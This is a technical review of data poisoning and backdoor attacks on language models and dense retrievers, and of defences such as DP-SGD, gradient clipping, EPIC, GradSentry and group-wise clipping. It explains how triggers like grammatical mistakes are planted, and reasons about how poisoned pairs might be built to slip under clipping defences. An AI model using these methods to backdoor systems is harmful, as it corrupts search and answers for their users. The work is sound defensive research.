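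BERT was more accurate on DBPedia with the defence, probably because the undefended run had trained badly. That run reached 95.6% accuracy, while the best published result was 99.4%. Stopping the attack probably doesn't explain the improvement, because a loose clipping norm of 0.1 also gave 99.0% accuracy while the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time.

The protection also appears abruptly as the clipping norm is reduced. For BERT on DBPedia, a norm of $10^{-4}$ left attack success at 99.4%, and a norm of $10^{-5}$ removed the backdoor. Xu and colleagues could find this threshold because they knew the trigger and so could measure the attack. An operator who doesn't know whether the data contains poison sees only the accuracy, which was almost the same at both settings. The paper is inconsistent about the threshold for the convolutional network. Its text gives an attack success of 0.8% at $10^{-4}$,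 but its full results list 98.8% at that norm and 0.2% at $10^{-5}$.

Xu and colleagues conclude that using clipping and noise together may be better than using either alone. Their results for BERT on TREC support this, since the combination cut attack success to 30.8% at 87.4% accuracy, whereas noise alone left it at 80.2% for about the same accuracy. On IMDb, their chosen combination gave 33.9% attack success at 86.8% accuracy. That was better than clipping or noise alone at the same strength, but slightly stronger noise without clipping gave 4.3% attack success at 86.4% accuracy.

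A better-informed attacker can make a smaller clipping norm necessary. When Xu and colleagues used the convolutional network's own gradients to choose the trigger words, the attack still succeeded 76.8% of the time on DBPedia with a clipping norm of $10^{-6}$. A norm of $10^{-7}$ stopped the attack but reduced accuracy from 98.4% to 96.8%. Clipping also lengthened training, from an average of 9 epochs to about 29 with a norm of $10^{-6}$.

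Each dataset in these experiments had a fixed number of poisons. Waheed and colleagues varied the number from 6 to 3,367. They trained a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 67,349 short texts to recognise positive and negative opinions, and used the meaningless word "cf" as a trigger. As a defence, they trained with DP-SGD at two privacy levels. Without poison or a defence, the model's accuracy was 95.8%.

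| Poisoned records | Attack success, no defence | Attack success and accuracy, $\varepsilon=8$ | Attack success and accuracy, $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4%, 94.4% | 1.3%, 90.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6%, 94.2% | 2.0%, 90.1% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7%, 94.1% | 50.2%, 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3%, 93.8% | 98.6%, 88.1% |

With 67 poisons, DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=8$ reduced attack success by 95 points and accuracy by less than two points. With 3,367 poisons, it reduced accuracy by about the same amount but gave almost no protection, so testing only one of these quantities could have made the defence look either excellent or useless.

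Waheed and colleagues also tested ONION, a filter that uses a language model to find and delete out-of-place words. It held attack success at about 8% however many poisoned examples they planted, because it removed the trigger itself, and it lowered accuracy by roughly two points. But ONION works only when the trigger stands out. When Zhao and colleagues used a biblical writing style as the trigger for a question-answering model, ONION left attack success at 93% or more on all four datasets.

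### Whether privacy or clipping does the work

Researchers disagree about why DP-SGD protects against poisoning. Ma, Zhu and Hsu, in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, credit the privacy guarantee, which weakens as the attacker adds poison. They define a cost that measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. If training satisfies differential privacy with $\delta=0$, and the cost cannot be negative, an attacker who wants to divide the expected cost by $\tau$ must change at least

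$$k \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log \tau$$

records. Dividing the cost by 100 therefore takes at least 47 records when $\varepsilon=0.1$, five when $\varepsilon=1$ and one when $\varepsilon=8$.

They tested the idea on small regression models made private by adding noise to the training objective or to the finished model, without clipping gradients. On 317 artificial data points, the attack grew more effective as the number of altered points rose from 20 to 100, and as $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.1 to 0.5. On a real red wine dataset, they altered 100 of 1,598 records and pushed the predicted quality of a poor wine towards the top score.

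The results of Waheed and colleagues fit the claim that protection fades, but the size of the effect fits less well. At $\varepsilon=8$ the formula guarantees almost no protection, since one poisoned record could be enough to divide the attacker's cost by 100, yet DP-SGD withstood 67 poisoned records. The formula also gives eight times as much protection at $\varepsilon=1$ as at $\varepsilon=8$, but attack success at the two levels differed by less than five points. Ma and colleagues had also noticed in their own experiments that privacy protected the models much better than the theory guaranteed.

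Some of that gap comes from imprecise privacy accounting. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* accounts for the privacy of DP-SGD more precisely and, on two image datasets, guarantees higher accuracy under poisoning than an earlier analysis did. But privacy cannot be the whole explanation, because clipping without noise is not private and still showed the same pattern in experiments by Hong and colleagues. On Purchase-100, it stopped most single poisons but failed when there were several.

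Oprea and Jagielski, who credit clipping instead, score a defence by its effect on the loss at the attacker's target. A score of 0 means the defence undoes the attack, 1 means the target is as vulnerable as under ordinary training, and anything higher means it is more vulnerable. Their classifiers distinguished handwritten 3s from 5s, and the attacker added five mislabelled copies of the target to the training data.

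Logistic regression with noise in the training objective did badly, and more privacy made it worse. The median score was 9.2 at $\varepsilon=2$, 16.5 at $\varepsilon=1$ and 27.3 at $\varepsilon=0.5$, while accuracy fell from 97.2% to 91.4%. The images easiest to poison were also the ones the private model most often mislabelled without any poison, so the high scores include damage from the defence itself as well as from the attacker.

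The results for clipping were better, but they do not show reliable protection. With a clipping norm of 0.2, the median score was 0.24 and accuracy fell only from 95.7% to 94.7%. But the median was 0.94 at a norm of 0.4, 1.95 at 0.1 and 5.67 at 0.05. The test had only 20 targets, and clipping beat ordinary training in 45% to 60% of cases at the three looser norms. This is good evidence that clipping can help even without a privacy guarantee, and that clipping too tightly can leave the target worse off.

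Clipping does not account for all of the protection, since Xu and colleagues stopped BERT's backdoors on IMDb and DBPedia with noise alone. Oprea and Jagielski themselves cite 2019 work on federated learning in which noise added protection beyond what clipping gave. They suggest that noise may affect the training of large neural networks differently from that of simple models.

Most of these results suggest that limiting each example's influence stops attacks that use few poisoned examples, with or without a privacy guarantee. Adding noise improves protection on some tasks but ruins accuracy on others. The value of $\varepsilon$ is a poor predictor of how well a particular model will resist an attack.

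### Poisons that imitate useful gradients

Some attackers design poisons around the gradients they will produce. In gradient matching, the attacker makes barely visible changes to correctly labelled images so that training on them has nearly the same effect as training on a target image with the wrong label.

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) studied this attack on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, or 1% of the training images. When a model was trained from scratch, only about 8% of the poisons were responsible for the attack's success. These poisons did not have the highest loss, so discarding high-loss examples removed many clean images and missed important poisons. But their gradients became isolated early in training, differing from one another and from those of the other images in their class.

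Their defence, EPIC, uses this isolation. After a few epochs, it selects a set of representative images in each class and assigns every image to the representative with the most similar gradient. EPIC discards any representative that has no other image assigned to it, and repeats the check every few epochs as training continues. The table compares EPIC with DP-SGD after 200 epochs, with EPIC choosing 10% or 30% of the images as representatives.

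| Defence | Attack success | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 94.95% | 1 h 18 min |
| DP-SGD | 2% | 80.71% | 1 h 23 min |
| EPIC, 10% | 2.3% | 92.50% | 1 h 50 min |
| EPIC, 30% | 0.7% | 87.05% | 1 h 28 min |

DP-SGD stopped the attack but lost 14 points of accuracy, while the milder version of EPIC was almost as effective and lost only about two and a half. DP-SGD reached only 70.34% accuracy after 40 epochs, so some of its apparent accuracy loss in short experiments comes from slow learning. EPIC was less effective against a backdoor with a hidden trigger, where it reduced attack success from 78.54% to 11.55% but also lowered accuracy from 94.42% to 88.28%.

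An attacker who knows about EPIC could try to give the poisons similar gradients, so they no longer look isolated. Yang and colleagues argue that this would take far more computation and might weaken the attack, but they leave part of the question to future work. The 3,970 identical coats in the Steinhardt attack would pass a check for isolated examples, because each copy has thousands of close neighbours.

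Filters for language models have since improved. Zhao and colleagues' GradSentry, which discards training examples whose gradients spread over many directions, cut attack success to zero in all 16 combinations of four question-answering datasets and four backdoors. Compared with an undefended model trained on the same poisoned data, accuracy rose in ten combinations and never fell by more than 1.7 points, even though the filter also discarded clean examples. These figures do not show how the filter affects accuracy when the training data is clean. Filtering took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a model with seven billion parameters. All four backdoors made the model add the same malicious link to its answers, and a subtler change in output might affect the gradients less.

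*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examined a more extreme attacker, who knows the model's weights and can add new poisons at every training step. This attacker works out a gradient that would harm the model, then searches for images that produce a similar one. On CIFAR-10, poisons making up 1% of each batch made training collapse in three of four runs with plain gradient descent. With Adam, which rescales each update, even 20% poison did not make training collapse, but it delayed the model's best result from epoch 4 to between epochs 17 and 34 and lowered its best validation accuracy from 67.1% to about 62%.

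Bouaziz and colleagues describe this attacker as impractical for now. They tested Adam and a robust method of averaging gradients, but not per-example clipping. Clipping might weaken the attack when only 1% of the batch is poisoned and each poisoned example generally must have a large gradient.

The noise in private training can help an attacker evade a second defence that looks for suspicious updates. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) tested this in federated learning. When attackers followed the privacy rules, tighter clipping weakened their backdoor. Attackers who skipped the added noise planted a strong backdoor, but two detectors consistently caught them because their updates looked different from everyone else's. A third attack, RING, disguised its updates as honest noisy ones, and its backdoor survived clipping by individual participants. Three of the defences worked better against RING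 when there was less privacy noise to conceal its updates.

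## Why gradient shaping is harder for retrievers, and what it does to ranking

A dense retriever trained with in-batch negatives uses each pair's document as a wrong answer for all the other queries in the batch. Deleting one pair therefore changes every remaining gradient, whereas deleting an example from a classifier's batch removes only that example's gradient.

This makes a poisoned pair harder to contain, and it can make containment very damaging to search quality. In *Synthetic Query Generation for Privacy-Preserving Deep Retrieval Systems*, Carranza, Kurakin and colleagues (2023) trained a retriever directly with DP-SGD, which clips each gradient and adds noise. Its nDCG@10 was 0.0523 at the loosest privacy setting they tried, compared with 0.2525 after ordinary training. They and the other researchers who have adapted DP-SGD to contrastive loss wanted to protect people's data and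 did not test resistance to poison.

### The gradient with respect to each score

Take a batch of $B$ queries, each with one relevant document, and let $s_{ij}$ be the score of query $i$ with document $j$. The contrastive loss for query $i$ is

$$L_i = -s_{ii} + \log\sum_{k=1}^{B} e^{s_{ik}}$$

Let $p_{ij}$ be document $j$'s share of the total for query $i$:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

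If $s_{ij}$ rises slightly, the logarithm rises at the rate $p_{ij}$. If document $j$ is also the query's own document, the first term falls at the rate 1. The derivative is therefore

$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = \begin{cases} p_{ii}-1 & \text{if } j=i\\ p_{ij} & \text{if } j\neq i\end{cases}$$

Training raises a score if its value is negative and lowers it if the value is positive. The shares add up to 1, so the upward pull on the query's own document, $1-p_{ii}$, equals the combined downward push on all the others. Together they total $2(1-p_{ii})$, which Kong, Muñoz Medina and Ribero (2023) also derive in *Differentially private optimization for non-decomposable objective functions*.

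### A batch of four

Suppose that pairs 1 to 3 are clean and an attacker planted pair 4. Each clean query scores 3 with its own document and 0 with the other two clean documents. The attacker has filled document 4 with popular search terms, so it scores 2 with every clean query. Query 4 is unrelated to anything in the batch and scores 0 with all four documents. The derivatives are:

| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 |
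|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss for query 1 | −0.32 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Loss for query 2 | 0.03 | −0.32 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Loss for query 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.32 | 0.25 |
| Loss for query 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

The obvious way to apply DP-SGD is to compute and clip one gradient per row. But the planted pair, pair 4, supplies the last column as well as the last row. Without pair 4, each clean query would pull its own document up by 0.09 and push the other two down by 0.05 each. With pair 4 in the batch, the pull rises to 0.32 and most of the push falls on document 4. Clipping the last row doesn't undo these changes, because they are in the clean queries' gradients.

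The extra influence may help or hurt the attacker, depending on their goal. The clean queries push document 4 away from themselves, which makes it less likely to appear in ordinary searches. That hurts an attacker who wants the document to appear for everyone, but it could help one who wants a backdoor that works only when a query contains a trigger, by keeping the document hidden from other queries.

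### Why the possible influence grows with the batch

Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution*, set out the worst case. Start with $B$ pairs, clip each query's gradient to length $C$, and add one more pair. Each of the $B$ existing gradients could swing from length $C$ in one direction to length $C$ in the opposite direction, a change of $2C$. The new query adds a gradient of up to $C$. The sum of the gradients can therefore change by as much as

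$$(2B+1)\,C$$

In a classifier the limit is $C$, whatever the batch size. In a retriever, adding the fourth pair to the batch of four gives a limit of $7C$, and adding the last pair to a batch of 128 gives $255C$. Real changes are usually much smaller, as the table above suggests, but a privacy guarantee has to cover the worst case, so the noise must grow in proportion to the limit. In the batch of 128, the sum of the clipped gradients has a length of at most $128C$. With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise along each direction would typically be about twice that.

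A larger batch, the usual remedy for noisy training, therefore stops working. Smaller batches reduce the noise but give each query fewer negatives, which DPR's results suggest would harm search quality.

An operator who only wants to weaken poison can leave out the noise, as Hong and colleagues did in many of their classifier experiments. Clipping each row would still cap the planted query's gradient at $C$, but it would not undo that query's effect on the clean queries' gradients, and it would give no guarantee. Because private training also adds noise, its retrieval scores are a poor guide to how much clipping alone would reduce search quality on clean data. That reduction may be considerably smaller.

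### Poisoned pairs that already match

Clipping acts only on gradients that are longer than the clipping norm, and some poisoned pairs should produce very short ones. This is reasoning from the formula and not an experimental finding. The gradient that changes the model's weights $\theta$ combines the gradients of the individual scores:

$$\nabla_\theta L_i = \sum_j \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_{ij}}\,\nabla_\theta s_{ij}, \qquad \lVert\nabla_\theta L_i\rVert \le 2(1-p_{ii})\,\max_j \lVert\nabla_\theta s_{ij}\rVert$$

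When a query and its document already match well, $p_{ii}$ is close to 1 and the gradient is close to zero.

Suppose query 4 in the batch of four is replaced with one that closely matches the planted document, document 4, scoring 5 with it and 0 with the rest. Document 4's share for that query rises from 0.25 to 0.98, and the combined pull and push falls from 1.5 to 0.04, compared with 0.64 for each clean query. If no score gradient is longer than 1, the planted query's gradient can't be longer than 0.04. A clipping norm of 0.1 would leave that gradient unchanged and might shorten the clean ones.

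Many retrievers divide their scores by a small number, the temperature, before computing the loss. A temperature of 0.01 multiplies the derivatives by 100. But it also turns a modest lead in similarity into a softmax probability very close to 1, so a well-matched pair can still have a small gradient.

An attacker could easily write pairs with small gradients, for instance by repeating the query's words in the document. But a small gradient also teaches the model very little, so the attacker would need many such pairs to plant a backdoor, and their gradients would all have to push in the same direction. Pairs that match in topic and also share an unusual feature might do this. The gradient also depends on the other documents in the batch. A hard negative that resembles the planted document would reduce $p_{ii}$ and make the gradient larger, so clipping would be more likely to shrink it.

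Results from classifiers give the argument some support. *HaS-Nets* (2020) tested gradient shaping on FashionMNIST with a clipping norm of 4 and a noise setting of 0.01. Conventional backdoors succeeded 10–20% of the time, while an attack with modified labels succeeded 63% of the time, possibly because its smaller gradients survived clipping. With more noise, the conventional attack did better than the modified one, perhaps because noise obscures small gradients more easily. If retrievers behave the same way, noise could counter some of the matching pairs that clipping misses, but it would also obscure small clean gradients.

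### Clipping the gradient of each score

Kong and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, clip at an earlier stage. Their method, Logit-DP, works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of $n$ matching pairs and score every query against every document.
2. Compute the gradient of each of the $n^2$ scores with respect to the weights.
3. Shorten any score gradient that is longer than a limit $b$.
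4. Multiply each one by its derivative from the contrastive loss, $p_{ij}$ or $p_{ii}-1$, and add them all up.
5. Add noise in proportion to the most that one pair could change this sum, then update the weights.

The advantage comes from the multipliers in step 4. Adding one document to a large batch usually changes each of the other shares only slightly. For cosine similarity, which always lies between −1 and 1, Kong and colleagues prove that one pair can change the sum by at most

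$$2\left(1+\frac{(n-2)e^2}{e^2+n-1}\right)b$$

This bound is $4.8b$ for a batch of four and $15.9b$ for a batch of 128, and it levels off as the batch grows, never exceeding about $16.8b$. These figures are not directly comparable with $7C$ and $255C$ because the limits $b$ and $C$ apply to different gradients.

The proof assumes no temperature. With a temperature of 0.01, which is common in practice, the scores range from −100 to 100 and $e^{200}$ replaces $e^2$ in the formula. The bound then becomes almost exactly $2(n-1)b$, which is $254b$ for a batch of 128, and most of the theoretical advantage disappears.

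Kong and colleagues tested the method by training an image encoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with $\varepsilon=5$ and a matching pair as the unit of privacy. They classified each test image by its three nearest neighbours, so they report no retrieval scores. With a small network, accuracy was 17.3%, compared with 21.2% without privacy and 17.4% for a simpler method that clips the whole batch's gradient once. With the larger ResNet18, accuracy was 20.2%, compared with 27.8% without privacy and 16.9% for the simpler method. ResNet18 therefore lost more than a quarter of its accuracy, although Kong and colleagues describe the method in their abstract as coming close to non-private performance.

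Logit-DP is also slow, because the number of scores grows with the square of the batch size. When Li, Gong and colleagues ran it on an image-text dataset, training took 72 hours, compared with 2.4 hours for plain DP-SGD.

### Splitting the batch into groups

Li, Gong and colleagues limit the number of queries that a pair can affect. Their method, DP-GCL, has these steps:

1. Draw a batch of matching pairs at random.
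2. Assign each pair at random to one of $K$ groups.
3. Compute the contrastive loss within each group, using only that group's documents as negatives.
4. Clip each group's gradient to length $C$.
5. Add up the clipped gradients, add noise, divide by $K$ and update the weights.

In the batch of four, suppose pairs 1 and 2 form one group and pairs 3 and 4 another. The planted pair can no longer change the losses for queries 1 and 2. It can affect only its own group's gradient, so it can change the sum by at most $2C$, however many groups there are.

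The design has to both draw negatives only from within each group and clip each group separately. If the program clipped each group but still drew negatives from the whole batch, one pair could alter all $K$ gradients and the bound would be $2KC$. If it used separate groups but clipped only their total, the bound would be $2C$, but the useful signal from the entire batch could never exceed $C$. DP-CLIP, an earlier method, has the same weakness because it clips the whole batch at once. It is also a poor defence against poison, as is clipping the batch average.

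The drawback of splitting a batch into groups is that each query has few negatives. Li, Gong and colleagues used batches of about 8,192 pairs in 512 groups, which leaves about 15 other documents for each query. They partly compensated by adding an altered copy of each negative, such as a cropped photograph or a caption with two sentences swapped. Larger groups generally gave better retrieval without noise, but groups of roughly 4 to 16 pairs worked best once noise was added, because smaller groups produce more separately clipped gradients to add up.

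They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that encodes images and text as comparable vectors, on photographs of pedestrians (PEDES and RSTPReid), clothing (Fashion) and medical scans (ROCO). The privacy guarantee applied to each pair of an image and its description. The table gives the percentage of text queries that returned the matching image in the top ten, at $\varepsilon=10$.

| Training | PEDES | RSTPReid | Fashion | ROCO |
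|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 10.7 | 11.7 | 2.4 | 20.2 |
| DP-SGD, clipping each query's gradient | 10.7 | 11.1 | 2.5 | 18.8 |
| Logit-DP | 12.4 | 12.6 | 3.1 | 19.5 |
| DP-CLIP | 13.3 | 14.4 | 3.0 | 20.5 |
| DP-GCL | 48.1 | 34.5 | 24.7 | 38.4 |
| Fine-tuning without privacy | 70.9 | 47.0 | 51.4 | 59.8 |

Plain DP-SGD left the model no better than it was before fine-tuning, and slightly worse on two datasets. The scores for the three older methods also overstate how well they worked. Their training was unstable, so Li, Gong and colleagues reported the best test accuracy at any point, and on this task accuracy later fell almost to zero.

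DP-GCL recovered much of the benefit of fine-tuning but still scored 12.5 to 26.7 points below training without privacy. Tighter privacy lowered its scores further, to 40.0, 21.4, 9.5 and 25.3 at $\varepsilon=1$. It needed little extra computation, taking 2.9 hours on PEDES compared with 2.4 for DP-SGD.

The design might resist a few poisoned pairs, since each could spoil only one of the 512 groups, but it would struggle against many. If 1% of the training pairs are poisoned, about 15% of groups of 16 contain at least one. If a fifth are poisoned, as in the backdoor attack of Long and colleagues, about 97% do. Clipping a mixed group also scales down its clean and poisoned gradients by the same factor, so one large poisoned gradient could still dominate the group.

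### Training on private synthetic queries

Carranza and colleagues avoid private contrastive training altogether. They assume that the documents are public and that only the users' queries need protection. Their method has three stages:

1. Fine-tune a language model with DP-SGD-style clipping and noise so that it writes a query for a given document.
2. Use the model to write a new query for each document in the training set.
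3. Train the retriever in the ordinary way on the new queries and the original documents.

In the first stage, the language model's loss has a separate term for each example, so clipping can limit each pair's influence separately. The later stages never use the real queries, and any computation on the output of a private procedure remains private. Retriever training can therefore use in-batch negatives without clipping or added noise.

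Carranza and colleagues worked with about 533,000 query-document pairs from MS MARCO, a dataset of Bing searches. They used versions of the T5 language model to write synthetic queries and another T5 model as the retriever's encoder. For comparison, they trained the same retriever on the real queries, once normally and once with DP-SGD. The table shows nDCG@10 on MS MARCO test queries, with T5-Base as the query writer.

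| Training data | No privacy | $\varepsilon=16$ | $\varepsilon=8$ | $\varepsilon=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real queries, with DP-SGD where private | 0.2525 | 0.0523 | 0.0386 | 0.0234 |
| Synthetic queries | 0.2590 | 0.2027 | 0.1912 | 0.1830 |

Direct private training reduced the retriever's nDCG@10 by 79% at $\varepsilon=16$ and by 91% at $\varepsilon=3$. Recall at 10 fell similarly, from 0.4098 to 0.0862 at $\varepsilon=16$. By contrast, DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=8$ only slightly reduced the accuracy of Waheed and colleagues' text classifier. Synthetic queries kept the retriever's loss to between 20% and 28%.

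The retrievers did better on other collections when Carranza and colleagues tested them on 11 BEIR datasets without further training. The mean nDCG@10 was 0.381 for ordinary training, 0.200 for direct private training at $\varepsilon=16$, and 0.367 for synthetic queries at the same $\varepsilon$. The damage from direct private training varied widely. On Quora, where the task is to find duplicate questions, the score fell from 0.813 to 0.686, but on HotpotQA, whose questions require information from more than one document, it fell from 0.523 to 0.142. Synthetic queries scored higher than ordinary training on two datasets, ArguAna and SciFact.

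This is the most direct evidence of how DP-SGD affects text ranking, but it probably exaggerates how much gradient shaping hurts ranking. Carranza and colleagues call their direct method naive and suggest that this explains its poor results. They describe searching for good settings for the query writer but not for the directly private retriever. Each score comes from a single training run. They also didn't test a retriever trained with clipping but without noise, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from clipping and how much from noise.

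The ordinary retriever's batch size is also unclear. Direct private training needs far more memory, because the program has to copy every pair into the calculation for every other pair. Carranza and colleagues write that this forced them to reduce the batch to 32, yet they also list 32 as the ordinary retriever's batch size. If the ordinary retriever had larger batches, some of its advantage came from having more negatives.

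DP-SGD on whole pairs is meant to protect both the query and the document, while the synthetic method protects only the query. The synthetic method also benefits from what T5 learned from public text, which may be why synthetic queries slightly outperformed real ones when neither was private.

Privacy lowers the quality of the queries. For example, T5-Base at $\varepsilon=3$ wrote "what is in this code for dfr1" for a passage about the cast of a Mickey Mouse programme. Using a larger model to write the queries helped up to a point. At $\varepsilon=3$, nDCG@10 was 0.1346 with T5-Small, 0.1830 with T5-Base, and only 0.1854 with the much larger T5-XL.

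Rewriting the queries might disrupt some poisoning attacks. If an attacker pairs a planted document with an unrelated query, the second stage replaces that query with one based on the document's text. But the planted document stays in the training set, now with a plausible query. Rewriting would therefore hinder an attacker who hides the trigger in documents less than one who relies on the exact wording of queries.

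In a privacy test that comes close to answering this question, Carranza and colleagues planted made-up training examples containing random ten-digit numbers and checked whether the query writer would reveal the numbers. Without private training, it leaked 67% of the numbers in examples repeated ten times and all of those in examples repeated 100 times. With private training at $\varepsilon=16$, it leaked none. Private training stopped the model from memorising the planted text, but a backdoor can rely on a general pattern across many examples, and the test did not measure any effect on ranking.

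### The missing experiment

A limited search of preprints on text and image-text retrieval found no study that used gradient shaping to train a retriever on poisoned pairs and measured the attack's success. Three related papers use other defences. *ProGRank* (2026) uses gradients to re-rank documents at search time and leaves training unchanged. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) defends CLIP during training. It reduced a backdoor's success rate from 78% to 0%, but counted misclassified images, not search results. *CleanCLIP* (2023) repairs a poisoned model by fine-tuning it after training.

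A direct test would naturally start with DPR on Natural Questions and the backdoor of Long and colleagues, because that backdoor's effect on an undefended retriever is already known. Each of the following runs would be done once on clean data and once on poisoned data, with the same batch size and number of training steps.

| Training run | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Ranking quality and attack success without a defence |
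| Clipping the batch average | Whether the clipping that many developers already use has any effect |
| Clipping each query's gradient | Protection when a pair can still act through the negatives |
| Groups of 16, no clipping | The cost of having fewer negatives |
| Groups of 16, each clipped | The further effect of clipping |
| Both kinds of per-query and group clipping, plus noise | Whether noise adds protection, and at what cost |

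To measure how much each defence reduces search quality, the experimenters would train with and without it on clean data and compare nDCG@10. On poisoned data, they would count how often a planted passage reaches the top $k$, with and without the trigger in the query. They would need several runs of each kind, because a small difference in nDCG@10 between single runs could be due to chance.

Experiments should vary the amount of poison from a few dozen pairs to a fifth of the training set, since DP-SGD stopped small backdoors in classifiers but failed against large ones. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) found that DP-SGD's success against backdoors in classifiers also depended on the clipping norm, the noise multiplier and the training settings, including the choice of optimiser. It suggests that a low learning rate combined with heavy noise and tight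 clipping may favour the attacker, because the model can barely learn the ordinary images but still picks up a striking, repeated trigger. Testing only one combination of settings could therefore make gradient shaping look much better or worse than it is.

The test also needs an adaptive attack. Standard poisoning attacks on classifiers try to make the loss highly sensitive to each planted example. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* explains that doubling this sensitivity normally halves the number of examples an attacker needs, but that clipping removes the benefit. An attacker who expects clipping would instead choose poison for the direction of its gradient. In a retriever, that attacker could use pairs that already match and share a trigger. Recording the gradient lengths of clean and planted pairs throughout training would show whether the gradients of such pairs stay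 below the clipping norm. Comparing runs with and without hard negatives would show whether harder competition pushes them above it.

Image-text retrieval would be a useful second test, because DP-GCL already works there and strong attacks exist. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), a backdoor triggered by particular words raised the attacker's hit rate at rank 1 from 0.38% to 92.66%, while the model's ordinary accuracy fell only from 33.43% to 32.03%. An experimenter could train the same model on the same poisoned captions with DP-GCL's grouping and clipping, first without noise, and measure both figures again.

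## Finding poisoned training pairs and repairing a backdoored retriever

Gradient shaping leaves poisoned pairs in the training data and is meant to limit their effect. An operator who suspects poison can instead look for the pairs and discard them, or repair a retriever that has already learned a backdoor. Most of these methods come from research on classifiers, and some work much less well on retrievers. The retrieval experiments mainly cover question answering and code search, in which a programmer describes a function in words and the model ranks pieces of code.

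### How the choice of negatives affects a backdoor

Long and colleagues' backdoor is triggered by grammatical mistakes. It is hard to spot in training data because every poisoned pair is still a correct match. The attacker takes a genuine question and the passage that answers it, and adds small mistakes to both, such as a wrong verb form or a missing article. Training with the contrastive loss then makes the retriever match ungrammatical questions with ungrammatical passages, whatever their subject. The mistakes are of 27 types found in essays by learners of English, so no single word or phrase identifies the poisoned pairs.

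Ordinary evaluation would hardly reveal the attack. DPR's top-5 accuracy on clean queries changed by between −1.1 and +0.6 points across five question-answering datasets when a fifth of the training pairs were poisoned and planted passages made up 0.048% of the corpus. On SQuAD, one of the five, a planted passage reached the top five for 52.2% of ungrammatical queries but only 1.5% of clean ones. A backdoored Contriever lost slightly more quality, with nDCG@10 on clean queries falling from 0.289 to 0.271. An operator could notice that loss only by comparing the model with a clean version.

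The attack's success depended heavily on the negatives used in training. On WebQuestions, which has about 2,400 training questions, Long and colleagues tried several mixtures of in-batch negatives and BM25 hard negatives. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Negatives for each query | Top-5 accuracy, clean queries | Planted passage in top 50, clean queries | Planted passage in top 50, ungrammatical queries |
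|---|---|---|---|
| 127 in-batch | 51.1 | 1.7 | 14.7 |
| 63 in-batch and 64 hard | 60.9 | 3.9 | 32.9 |
| 127 in-batch and 128 hard | 59.7 | 3.7 | 35.3 |
| 128 hard | 60.2 | 40.9 | 82.7 |

Adding 128 hard negatives to the 127 in-batch ones improved accuracy by 8.6 points but more than doubled the attack's success. Vulnerability did not always rise with accuracy, however. A retriever trained with hard negatives alone was far more vulnerable than one trained with a mixture, but no more accurate, to within a point. A developer who uses only hard negatives could therefore add in-batch ones and cut the attack's success by more than half, with almost no loss of accuracy. Hard negatives alone also made the backdoor easier to notice, because planted passages appeared in the top 50 for 40.9% of clean queries.

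Long and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether the negatives contain grammatical mistakes. When a fifth of the pairs are poisoned, about 25 of a query's 127 in-batch negatives are ungrammatical. The loss pushes a poisoned query away from those 25 passages even though they share its trigger, so the model learns not to treat mistakes as a sign of relevance. Hard negatives come mostly from clean text. If a poisoned query is trained only against hard negatives, its own passage is usually the only ungrammatical one, and the model can pick it out by its mistakes.

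Adding the hard negatives also raised the total number of negatives from 127 to 255. This increase alone does not explain the difference in vulnerability, because the run with 63 in-batch and 64 hard negatives, also 127 in total, was much more vulnerable than the run with 127 in-batch negatives. However, the run with hard negatives probably used a batch half the size, which could also have had an effect.

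A more direct test kept the poisoned pairs in training but removed poisoned passages from the negatives. With 63 in-batch and 64 hard negatives, the attack's success rose from 32.9% to 72.7%. With 127 in-batch negatives, it rose from 14.7% to 25.7%. This supports the explanation, although removing passages also left each query with fewer negatives, and clean accuracy fell by 3.0 and 4.7 points respectively. The result also suggests that a filter could make the backdoor stronger if it removed suspicious passages from the negatives but left their pairs in the training set.

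An operator can also remove the trigger from the query. In a test on a smaller corpus of 210,000 passages, Long and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the ungrammatical queries. The share of queries with a planted passage in the top 50 fell from 15.3% to 1.3%, about the same as for clean queries. They warn that rewriting may change what the user meant, and they did not measure how it affects accuracy. Rewriting also adds a language model call to every search.

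### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Spectral signatures and activation clustering are the two best-known methods for finding poisoned training examples. Both methods first train a model on the suspect data and extract its vector for each example. The operator then discards the examples with suspicious vectors and trains a new model on the rest.

Spectral signatures, a method from computer vision, assumes that poisoned examples share an unusual feature that shifts their vectors in the same direction. Let $R(x_i)$ be the vector for example $x_i$, and let $\bar R$ be the average vector. The method finds the direction $v$ along which the vectors vary most, and gives each example the score

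$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\right)^2$$

The operator estimates the largest share of the data that could be poisoned and discards one and a half times that share, starting with the highest-scoring examples. With 10,000 examples and an estimate of 5%, the operator discards 750. At least 250 of these would be clean even if the scores ranked every poisoned example above the clean ones, and all 750 would be clean if the data contained no poison.

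Activation clustering divides the vectors into two groups of similar examples and treats the smaller group as poisoned.

In classification, a defender can apply spectral signatures to one class at a time. The clean examples in a class resemble one another, which makes poisoned ones easier to detect. Retrieval pairs have no classes, so the direction of greatest variation may simply separate questions about sport from questions about medicine.

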